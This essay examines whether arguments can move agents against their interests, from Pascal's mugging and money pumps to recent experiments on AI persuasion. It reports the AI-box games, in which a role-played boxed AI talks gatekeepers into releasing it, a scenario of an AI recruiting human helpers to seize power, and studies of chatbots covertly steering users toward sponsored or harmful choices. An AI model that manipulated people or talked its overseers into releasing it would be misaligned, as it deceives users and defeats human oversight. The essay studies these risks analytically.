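Some arguments seem to work on an agent that has made no factual mistake. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. He promises to bring back double its contents the next day, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal refuses. When the mugger offers 2,000 times, Pascal answers that a bigger promise is less believable, since he doubts that the man has that much money.

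The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal values happy days without limit, so twice as many are always twice as good, and he thinks the contents of his wallet are worth one happy day. He believes there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Multiplying by the probability gives an expected 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up. Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

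Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. The mugging works even though Pascal knows exactly what the mugger is doing and why. By his own calculation, he isn't acting against his interests. But he will almost certainly get nothing, and the mugger can come back every night with the same offer.

The mugger's speech is also nearly universal. He could say to anyone, "Pay me, and I'll give you enough of whatever you value to make it worth your while." This would persuade any coherent agent whose utilities have no upper limit and whose doubts don't grow as fast as the promises. A paperclip maximizer or a perfect altruist might well be such an agent. But other coherent agents can refuse, so the speech isn't universally compelling even for rational agents in the thin sense.

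If Pascal had a bounded utility function, so that no outcome could be worth more to him than a million happy days, the offer would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day and he would keep his wallet. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates a problem with this response. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with that probability cut by another 0.1 percent, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. A bounded utility function would let him stop trading, but only because at some point no increase in the prize, however vast, would make up for a tiny drop in its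 probability. If he rejects that implication, he must either accept the last ticket or deny that "better than" is transitive.

A bound also has odd effects on an agent that cares about everyone. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe's total value may already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would count for almost nothing. A bound also doesn't stop every mugging. An agent whose limit is a trillion happy days can still hand its wallet to anyone it thinks has a better than one in a trillion chance of keeping their promise.

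Pascal could treat anything below some probability, such as one in a billion, as impossible. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that ten more years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each less likely than that. If he followed the rule literally, he would ignore them all. In their repaired version, the agent ignores only the very best and very worst possibilities, up to a small total probability, but they think even this makes an agent implausibly timid.

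*Doubting big promises more.* Pascal's first reply was a good one, and the economist Robin Hanson made it into a rule known as a leverage penalty, according to the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*. Under this rule, the prior probability that one person's choice has an enormous effect falls in proportion to the size of the effect, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Yudkowsky objected that an agent using the penalty could dismiss such claims even when they are probable enough to act on. For example, a chemist with good evidence that her vaccine will save a billion lives would have to overcome odds of a billion to one before she believed it.

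Pascal might also say that some other stranger could be waiting to reward him just as richly for *keeping* his wallet. If that is equally likely, the two chances cancel. But with rewards this large, even the slightest difference in probability determines which choice is better, and the mugger will say that his turning up in person makes his reward the more likely one.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that expected utility fails when values are huge, and that people can stop using it then without being irrational. Most people in the alley would probably do this. But the agent then needs some other way to decide when a calculation is too strange to act on, and a persuader can argue about that too. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no magic and warns that humanity will perish within years unless Pascal does as he says. Some warnings about humanity's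 survival deserve attention, so Pascal can't ignore them all.

I would keep the bounded utility function for an agent that has to deal with strangers, since its oddities arise mostly in remote cases.

### Preferences that lead to a sure loss

Unbounded utilities cause trouble even without a mugger. *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* proves that they conflict with the very plausible principle that improving every prize in a lottery improves the lottery. Take a ticket with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of one happy day, a 1/8 chance of three days, a 1/16 chance of nine, and so on, with the prize tripling each time. Whatever Pascal wins, even if it is nothing, he would rather have a coin flip between nothing and the next prize up. For example, one day for certain is worth 1 to him, and an even chance of three days is worth 1.5. He would give up a quarter of a day for the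 swap whatever he wins. But the swaps leave him with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of one day, a 1/8 chance of three, and so on, which is the lottery he started with, so he has given up a quarter of a day and gained nothing.

Several commenters replied that this needs infinitely many possible prizes, and that an agent could have unbounded utilities if it never considered such lotteries. But the agent would have to give these lotteries zero or almost zero probability. One commenter noted that the universal prior doesn't do this, because it favors whatever a short program can describe, and a short program can describe such a lottery.

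Agents with simpler faults are easier to exploit. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: (A) a full professorship at $5,000, (B) an associate professorship at $5,500 and (C) an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower. But she prefers C to A, because it pays a lot more. She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

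If she knows what the dean is planning, she can take C and stop there. But he can change the order of his offers:

1. He offers to let her keep A for good if she pays $20 now.
2. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C.

The agent reasons backward. She would take C at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and she prefers A even at that price. She therefore pays $20 for a contract she already has, even though she knows all the offers in advance.

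The book points out that losing money to somebody who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality. The trusting judge lost to someone who knew more, but the candidate knows everything the dean knows and loses because of her own preferences. An agent with coherent preferences can't be made to lose this way, whatever anyone says to it.

It is less clear how much coherence rationality requires. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing if the number is 1, $5 million if it is 2 to 11, and $1 million otherwise. If both options instead pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people prefer the gamble. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility, although some decision theorists consider them reasonable. Someone with these preferences who is about to take the certain million knows that he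 would switch to the gamble if he learned that the number was 11 or lower. Ahmed and Salow observe that a bookmaker could charge him a dollar not to tell him whether it is. Either these common preferences are irrational, or some rational agents should pay to avoid free information.

### Changing what the agent wants

The dean works with preferences the candidate already has, but a persuader might instead try to replace them. The standard account has no rule for changing utilities, so under it an argument can't alter an agent's ultimate values. Real agents, however, are physical systems, and what they hear can change what they care about.

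Consider a father who is saving for his daughter's education. A wine merchant invites him to a course of tastings, and the father correctly predicts that by the end of it he would care only about wine. He would then spend the savings happily. But he has to decide now, and what he wants to know now is what the tastings would do for his daughter. Let u be his present utilities and v the ones he would have afterward. Let a(u) and a(v) be the acts that each would lead him to choose. Since a(u) is by definition the best act according to u:

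Σₕ P(h) u(a(v), h) ≤ Σₕ P(h) u(a(u), h)

By his present values, then, he can't expect to gain from the change in what he would choose, and he loses if the new choice is worse for his daughter, so he declines the invitation.

Other things aren't always equal, though. The father might accept if the merchant paid four years of tuition in advance. Hume's sensible knave might welcome an argument that made him sincerely honest, if people could see the change and would then trust him with better business. He would give up future chances to steal, but the change would be worthwhile by his present selfish values. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes already wants one of her desires to change.

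An argument can also show people what they valued all along. A medical student may realize, while talking to a friend, that she never wanted to be a surgeon and was only trying to please her parents. Her interests haven't changed, and giving up a lucrative career serves them. She may find it hard to tell her case from the father's, because a man who has come to love wine may also say he has finally discovered what matters to him. It helps to ask whether she would have approved of the conversation beforehand, knowing how it worked and where it would lead, but she may not be able to answer.

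An agent that would refuse one large change to its values may accept the same change in small steps. For example, a woman wants to give 20 percent of her income to charity. Missing her ideal by one percentage point is as bad for her as losing $1, by two points $4, and by ten points $100. A speaker offers her $1.50 to attend a talk that will lower her ideal by one point. By her present values she gains 50 cents, so she goes. The speaker then repeats the offer, and each time it is an equally good deal by her new values. After ten talks she has collected $15 and gives 10 percent, which she would originally have paid $100 to prevent. If she foresees the whole series, and refusing would end it, she turns down the first talk.

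The father and the charitable woman can protect themselves only if they foresee the change. They can't use Good's theorem to foresee it, because the theorem assumes that utilities stay the same. A father who opens the merchant's catalogue just to compare prices may find it useful by the theorem's standards and still come away in love with wine. To know whether the catalogue is safe, he would have to know how reading it would change him, and he may be able to find that out only by reading it.

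## If no argument moves every mind, might some argument still move each person?

An argument only has to work on the father with the wine catalogue to put him in danger, even if it would fail on other minds. Yudkowsky showed in 2008 that for every argument there is a possible mind that rejects it, but that mind may be a machine nobody has built. For each person, there could still be an argument that would move them, just as every front door in a town can have its own key even if no master key opens them all.

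This matters to a *reviewer*, someone who reads the case for a proposal, such as a loan or a drug trial, and approves or rejects it. A persuader who wants her approval needs only an argument that works on her. The same argument may also work on her colleagues, since Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* allows that some arguments might persuade all humans, although its one example is a joke.

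### The reviewer as a function

We can model the reviewer as a function that takes a message and returns yes or no. If she returns no to every message, nobody can talk her into anything, but she also never approves a good proposal and is no use to her employer. So every useful reviewer says yes to at least one message. This is trivial and mostly harmless, since she is supposed to approve good proposals. The danger depends on whether any message would get her to approve a bad proposal, and whether a persuader can find and deliver it.

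A reviewer can approve a bad proposal if she knows it only from the message. Suppose a loan officer approves a farmer's letter asking for money to build a barn. A swindler then sends an identical letter about a farm that doesn't exist. The model treats the loan officer as a function, which gives the same answer to the same message, so she approves his loan too. To treat the two differently, she needs information that the swindler can't copy, perhaps from visiting the farm. A reviewer who could check every proposal perfectly for herself would never approve a bad one. The model therefore shows that a reviewer is at risk wherever she has to take the persuader's word, but it doesn't prove that every reviewer has a fatal message.

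A reviewer can't learn from experience that she is safe from every persuader. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words and 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 500. Most are gibberish, but a reviewer who has correctly rejected a million bad proposals has still seen almost none of the messages a persuader could send. Her good record against ordinary persuaders is therefore weak evidence about how she would do against an extraordinary one. But the number of possible messages doesn't show that one of them would work, just as the number of possible minds didn't show that one of them would reject a particular argument.

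A real person also changes as she listens. Her answer depends on her mood, on what she heard yesterday and on whether she has caught the persuader in a lie, so the function describes her only at one moment. A persuader who tries a thousand messages on her will make her suspicious long before he finishes, so he might do better to test his arguments elsewhere. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI, suggested that someone with an accurate simulation of a person could try arguments on it and keep the ones that work. A persuader could also sort people into types and learn which arguments suit each type.

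### Choosing what to disclose

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studied how hard it is to find a persuasive message when the persuader tells only the truth but chooses which facts to disclose. The hearer follows Bayes' rule and, like Nora with her coin, doesn't allow for what he left out. Let F be the set of facts he could disclose, E the claim he wants her to believe, and p the probability he wants her to give it. He needs a selection R from F such that:

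P(E | R) ≥ p

Suppose a necklace disappears from a hotel. The manager knows that one of twelve people took it, seven staff and five guests, and she thinks each of them equally likely. In fact a guest called Kit took it. Kit's lawyer wants her to be at least 75 percent sure that it was a member of staff, because she will then stop searching the guests' rooms. He knows three facts:

- The thief is over thirty. This clears two guests, Ada and Bo, and two of the staff.
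- The thief has dark hair. This clears two other guests, Cy and Di, and another two of the staff.
- The thief was out of the dining room at nine. This clears Ada, Bo, Cy and the remaining three staff.

| Facts the lawyer discloses | Staff still suspected | Guests still suspected | Chance that it was staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Age | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Hair | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Dining room | 4 | 2 | 67% |
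| Age and hair | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Age and dining room | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Hair and dining room | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The dining room is the best single fact to disclose, but a lawyer who starts with it can't reach 75 percent, whatever he adds. He can reach it only by disclosing age and hair instead. Each fact changes the value of the others, so he can't judge them one at a time. With three facts he can try all eight selections, but forty facts allow about a trillion and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰. The manager's job is much easier because she just crosses off the names and counts who is left.

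A yes-or-no problem is in the class *P* if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in *NP* if some algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. An *NP-complete* problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem there, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve them all. Wojtowicz proves that the persuader's problem is NP-complete, which means that a persuasive selection of facts is easy to adopt but, in the worst case, hard to find.

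Wojtowicz's theorem is true, but the proof contained a mistake. The proof set the threshold at 100 percent, and Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, showed that this case is easy. A fact can only rule possibilities out, so a persuader who wants to produce certainty should disclose everything. If that doesn't work, no smaller selection will. Kit's lawyer, for example, cannot make the manager certain that it was staff, because no true fact clears Kit.

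Grastien then gave a new proof that the general problem is hard, using an NP-complete puzzle called *exact cover*. In this puzzle, you have a set and some groups of its members, and you must decide whether you can choose groups that together include every member exactly once. The lawyer is solving such a puzzle. He wants to clear Ada, Bo, Cy and Di, but each time a fact clears one of them it also clears a member of staff, so he must avoid clearing anyone twice. Age and hair together clear each of the four once. Grastien showed how to turn any exact cover puzzle into a persuasion problem, so a fast method for the lawyer would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

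### How much protection is that?

Nobody has proved that the lawyer's search takes exponential time, or even that no fast method exists. If P equals NP, a fast method does exist. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) that whether P equals NP is still an open question and that he expects they are not equal.

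Researchers used to rely on a stronger conjecture, the *exponential-time hypothesis*. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. The algorithm doesn't help persuaders in practice. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it doesn't cover NP problems in general, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

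A bigger weakness in the protection is that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is often easy. In Nora's case, each head multiplied the odds of a weighted coin by 1.6 and each tail multiplied them by 0.4, whatever else she had heard, so the persuader only had to mention the heads. Fortnow likewise notes that even if P and NP differ, some programs may work well on the problems people care about.

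*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) studies a persuader who decides in advance what evidence to show in each situation he might face. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee him a result even roughly close to the best possible. But a swindler who wants one loan doesn't need a guarantee, and he can try another bank if the first is hard to persuade.

Wojtowicz compared persuasion with mathematical proof because both are easier to check than to find. But while checking a proof establishes that the theorem is true, the hotel manager who checks the lawyer's arithmetic learns only that two facts, taken by themselves, make a false conclusion 75 percent likely. She needs the fact he left out to discover that the conclusion is false.

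### Could words make anyone do anything?

The American economist Bryan Caplan told the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he didn't think any arrangement of words, even from an infinitely intelligent persuader, could convince him to kill himself in the next ten seconds. He thought the persuader might never succeed, even with more time.

Caplan is probably right, but he chose an act that he would strongly resist and would recognize for what it was. A stranger can send a driver toward a collapsed bridge by saying, "The road ahead is clear." A reviewer who approves a bad proposal is more like the driver, because she thinks she is doing her job.

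People who disagree about *superpersuasion*, persuasion beyond what any human can manage, often have different abilities in mind. One scale that has come up in online discussions has five levels:

| Level | What the persuader can do | Have humans done it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people less well than a friend or a good salesman would | Yes |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade people about as well as the best salesman at a local car dealership | Yes |
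| 3. Charismatic leader | Win people over to goals quite unlike the ones they had | A few have, in favorable circumstances |
| 4. Hypnotic | Sway huge numbers of people with individually tailored appeals, or get someone to act wholly out of character | Not reliably, since hypnotists seem to need willing subjects |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make anyone do anything the body is capable of | No |

The case against unlimited persuasion is strongest at level 5. Text and speech are narrow channels, and intelligence can't always make up for a lack of means. A chess program that beats every human on equal terms may still lose to an ordinary player if it starts with half its pieces. A persuader also knows little about the brain he is addressing. Two computers can show the same picture while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. Brains may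 also be chaotic, like the weather, in which case small errors in a persuader's model would soon ruin his predictions.

These obstacles matter less at the lower levels. A forecaster who can't predict the weather on a particular day next July still knows that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a salesman doesn't need to predict individual neurons, and he can make up for much of what he doesn't know by watching the customer's face and changing his pitch. But one commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that even at these levels, machines may take longer to overtake us at persuasion than at mathematics. Humans have long gained from persuading one another, so evolution has probably made us much better at it than at mathematics.

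On the other side, people have talked others into extreme acts; Charles Manson's followers, for example, murdered for him. But another commenter noted that Manson also used drugs and power games, and that his followers had chosen to join him. His success shows that some people will kill after enough of the right treatment, but it leaves open whether words alone would have the same effect on any given person.

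A more general argument is that if a person is physically able to do something, some state of her brain would make her do it. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to put light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine light on it, and a seizure is far cruder than a deliberate act. Even if the brain state exists, there may be no sentence that would produce it.

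Artificial neural networks provide better evidence that the right input might be enough. Someone who knows a network's internal numbers can compute a tiny change to a photograph that people wouldn't notice but that makes the network mistake one object for another. If brains have similar weaknesses, some sequence of words or sounds might set off a very specific reaction. But an attacker can search for the change by running the network as often as he likes, and nobody can do that with a reviewer's brain. The comparison is a reason not to rule out level 5, though I think it is a weak reason to expect it.

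### Slightly better than human

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could do serious harm without the highest levels of persuasive ability. Lenin and other revolutionaries took over countries with human powers of persuasion. An AI could back several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress, so it would depend less on luck than any one of them. The essay cites people who have wrecked their lives under the influence of chatbots as evidence that an AI could find helpers. It concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Its expectation that smarter models will sway others too is a guess.

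The essay is right that a persuader who can choose his target has an easier task. He only needs to find one person he can persuade, even if he has no argument that would work on the others. Suppose a company has 200 reviewers, any of whom can approve a payment, and a swindler has a 1 percent chance of fooling each of them. If their responses are independent, his chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

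The essay was a reply to a friend who thought that societies are harder to attack than software because people notice strange events and push back. Such pushback does lower the swindler's chances. If the first reviewer to catch him warns the other 199, and they then reject everything he sends, he has to fool the first one he approaches, so his chance falls back to 1 percent.

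## How far have people been persuaded against their judgment or interests?

The swindler's 1 percent chance of fooling a reviewer was invented, but researchers have since measured how often real persuaders succeed. Most of this work was done in the last two years, and most of it tested AI persuaders. Long before any AI could hold such a conversation, Yudkowsky tried to settle the matter by playing the part of an AI himself.

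### The AI-box games

In 2002, some people proposed keeping an advanced AI sealed in a computer, able only to exchange text with a human gatekeeper, until it had convinced everyone it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI much smarter than a human would talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. They answered that they couldn't imagine anything it might say that would change their minds.

Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat with a gatekeeper, who could be as determined as he liked to keep the AI confined. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let the AI out.

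Those two games had only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours' talk. Afterward, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set, and said that he had already kept to the AI player's side of it:

- The AI player can't offer or threaten anything outside the game, such as a bribe.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but he can resist by any means, including bad logic and flat refusal.
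- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that here it is. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. In all, three of his five gatekeepers let him out.

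Yudkowsky rightly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games with one persuader who chose his opponents can't establish a success rate. Nobody else knows why the losers gave in. He may have out-argued them, or they may have decided that a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously, which could easily be worth more to them than $10. In a July 2002 mailing list message, Yudkowsky explained that he kept the conversations secret because readers would otherwise say that they wouldn't have been convinced by *that*. They might have been right, since an argument that persuades one person can fail on another, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking what happened.

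Yudkowsky wrote that the point of the games was to show that people were wrong to conclude there was no persuasive argument just because they couldn't imagine one. The games do support this, since Russell and McFadzean could have won by saying no for two hours, and they said yes. The two later gatekeepers who held out show that some people can resist a skilled human for that long, though a better persuader might have moved them too.

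A real reviewer would be safer than the gatekeeper in some ways, because she could take the week, test the cure and ask a colleague, but she would be less safe in others. In a later game between two other people, the gatekeeper objected, as a bureaucracy might, that a test was illegal or that somebody else had to be consulted, and the AI player ran out of time. Under Yudkowsky's rules this counts as a win for the gatekeeper, even though the gatekeeper had already let the AI release nanobots into the atmosphere.

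### Changing people's opinions

Recent experiments are far larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The participant's partner, assigned at random, was an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about something unpolitical. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

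The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best of them could win £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the unpolitical chat did, and it beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
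|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and practiced against the AI that had beaten them. They could see which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward they used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

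The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly a debater's length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

The AI seems to have persuaded people by saying more, rather than by finding the right argument for each person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when slowed down, and the groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, whether they were human or AI. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods: those who heard a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Like the trusting judge, they took in what they heard without a good idea of how accurate it was.

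Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. Many of those the AI persuaded had probably started near the middle of the scale, since the average shift was about 13 points. The roughly half it did not persuade may still be open to some other argument, because each conversation was short and the AI was instructed to rely on one strategy, supplying information.

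Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again in September 2026, typically ten months after they had talked, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring if the worry is an election next year, but less so for decisions made immediately, such as when a loan officer approves a loan on the day she reads the letter.

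The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant donated to Save the Children. An AI competed with 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. When the researchers offered another £1 some months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

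A person who gives 21 pence to children in need has probably not acted against her interests, since most people care about such children at least that much. Talking to an AI also doesn't always change what people give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would split the prize with a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. However, ChatGPT and the human partners were there to advise, while the AI in the other experiment was instructed to raise donations.

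### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation, which their partner spends entirely on trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

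The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether to support payments of $1,500 a month, these effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The results differed partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it bears on jobs and money, which people often discuss. After five weeks, few users had come across the topic, so the researchers added a news story and some suggested questions to prompt more conversations about economics. Even so, 40 percent of the covert group never came across it.

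But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even users who encountered the topic shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it in a conversation about something else, while the openly persuasive one wrote 212. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic were no more persuaded than the rest.

Secrecy alone doesn't seem to make persuasion weak. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media at length with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give some of them a favorable view. These conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

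Users in the covert persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Some of them sensed that something was wrong, even if they hadn't worked out what the chatbot was doing.

### Steering people to worse choices

Someone who changes her mind about basic income may be better informed than before, so the change alone doesn't show that she was persuaded against her interests. To test for that, researchers need to know what participants want and then have someone try to persuade them to act against it.

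In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Most participants chatted with a persuader as they answered, either an AI model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) or another person whom the researchers paid to succeed. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, the persuader argued for the wrong answer. Participants knew the advice might not be helpful.

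| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people got about 1.5 fewer questions right out of every ten. This is the clearest case of people acting against their interests, because they wanted the right answers and had money at stake. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, accuracy fell from 75.3 percent to 57.8 percent.

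The last column is more encouraging. A participant who ignored every message would have scored about 70 percent, and those who listened did about as well overall, because good advice helped them nearly as much as bad advice hurt them. They did much worse only when the persuader was lying, so the overall result doesn't apply to a swindler, who would lie every time.

Participants also learned to be more careful about following Claude. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this gap shrank by about a point with each further question. Participants who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterward, with the rate falling from 73 percent to about 60. The suspicious judge did the same when she acquitted the third defendant. Catching a human arguing for the wrong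 answer made no difference, though it isn't clear why.

Shoppers were easier to steer than quiz takers, but it is less clear that they lost anything. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. Clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning lowered this only to 55.5 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing, about 41 percent chose a sponsored book, but only 15 percent of its users noticed any bias.

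The researchers then offered each person $1 in place of the book. People who had talked to the promoting chatbot kept their books about as often as anyone else. Most of those who kept their books did so again even after learning which books were sponsored and why the chatbot had praised them. The chatbot changed what people chose, but they may have lost nothing by it. Roughly two thirds of all participants preferred the dollar, which suggests that many didn't care much which book they got. It is easier to move someone between two books he likes equally than toward one he would regret.

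In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems involving money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option in a money problem might be a product that the buyer would come to depend on. When a manipulative assistant secretly tried to lead people to a harmful option, about 60 percent of choices about money shifted to one, compared with about 30 percent with a neutral assistant (the abstract gives 35.8 percent, and the results section 28.3). For the emotional problems, the figures were about 42 percent and 13 percent. Most people rated the manipulative assistant as helpful.

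These effects are large, but the choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything. A person may follow a chatbot's advice on an imaginary purchase that she would think about for days if the money were hers. The researchers also decided which options were harmful. For the emotional problems, they treated active coping as the good option, but someone who would rather vent to a friend could reasonably disagree.

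*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports experiments on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some first talked to an AI that covertly promoted one fund, while others read cards with a similar slant. To make the choices feel real, the researchers then paid everyone a small bonus, £1 in Britain, which they could keep or stake on the plan they had chosen. People who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake it than those who had read the cards.

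In the health experiments, where people could spend their bonus on a food supplement, talking to the AI made no clear difference to what they did. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so the finance experiments measured how willing people were to take a risk, and no one's bonus doubled or halved in a market. Staking a pound on a fund also isn't obviously a mistake.

Neither study found that manipulative tactics mattered much. Sabour and colleagues gave one version of their assistant a list of established psychological tactics, and it led people to harmful options no more often than the version that had only a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of theirs to use tactics such as guilt and fear. In the policy experiments, 30 percent of its replies contained at least one such tactic, compared with 9 percent for a version without that instruction, but the two were about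 equally persuasive. This fits the British experiments on opinion, in which ordinary factual claims accounted for most of the persuasion.

Akbulut and colleagues also explain that measured losses are so small because researchers can't ethically do real harm to the people they study. Researchers can only ask participants to imagine serious harm, as Sabour and colleagues did, or put a small bonus at risk. We therefore know much more about whether AI can make people lose small sums than about whether it can make them lose their savings.

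### Do the effects carry over to the world?

Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate how far AI persuasion threatens democracies. A company that wants its chatbot to persuade people has to make it raise politics more often or argue harder, which users or outside auditors are then more likely to notice. Their own study may exaggerate the danger, since they paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. It may also understate the danger, because they gave the chatbot cautious instructions and no special training in persuasion, and its users knew they were in a study.

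Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree. They acknowledge that 14 minutes of attention is hard to get from people who aren't paid for it, and that an AI may do less well against a friend or a doctor than it did against strangers. Both groups found that a sustained conversation with an AI changes minds. They still disagree about how often people will have such conversations, which depends on habits that are changing quickly.

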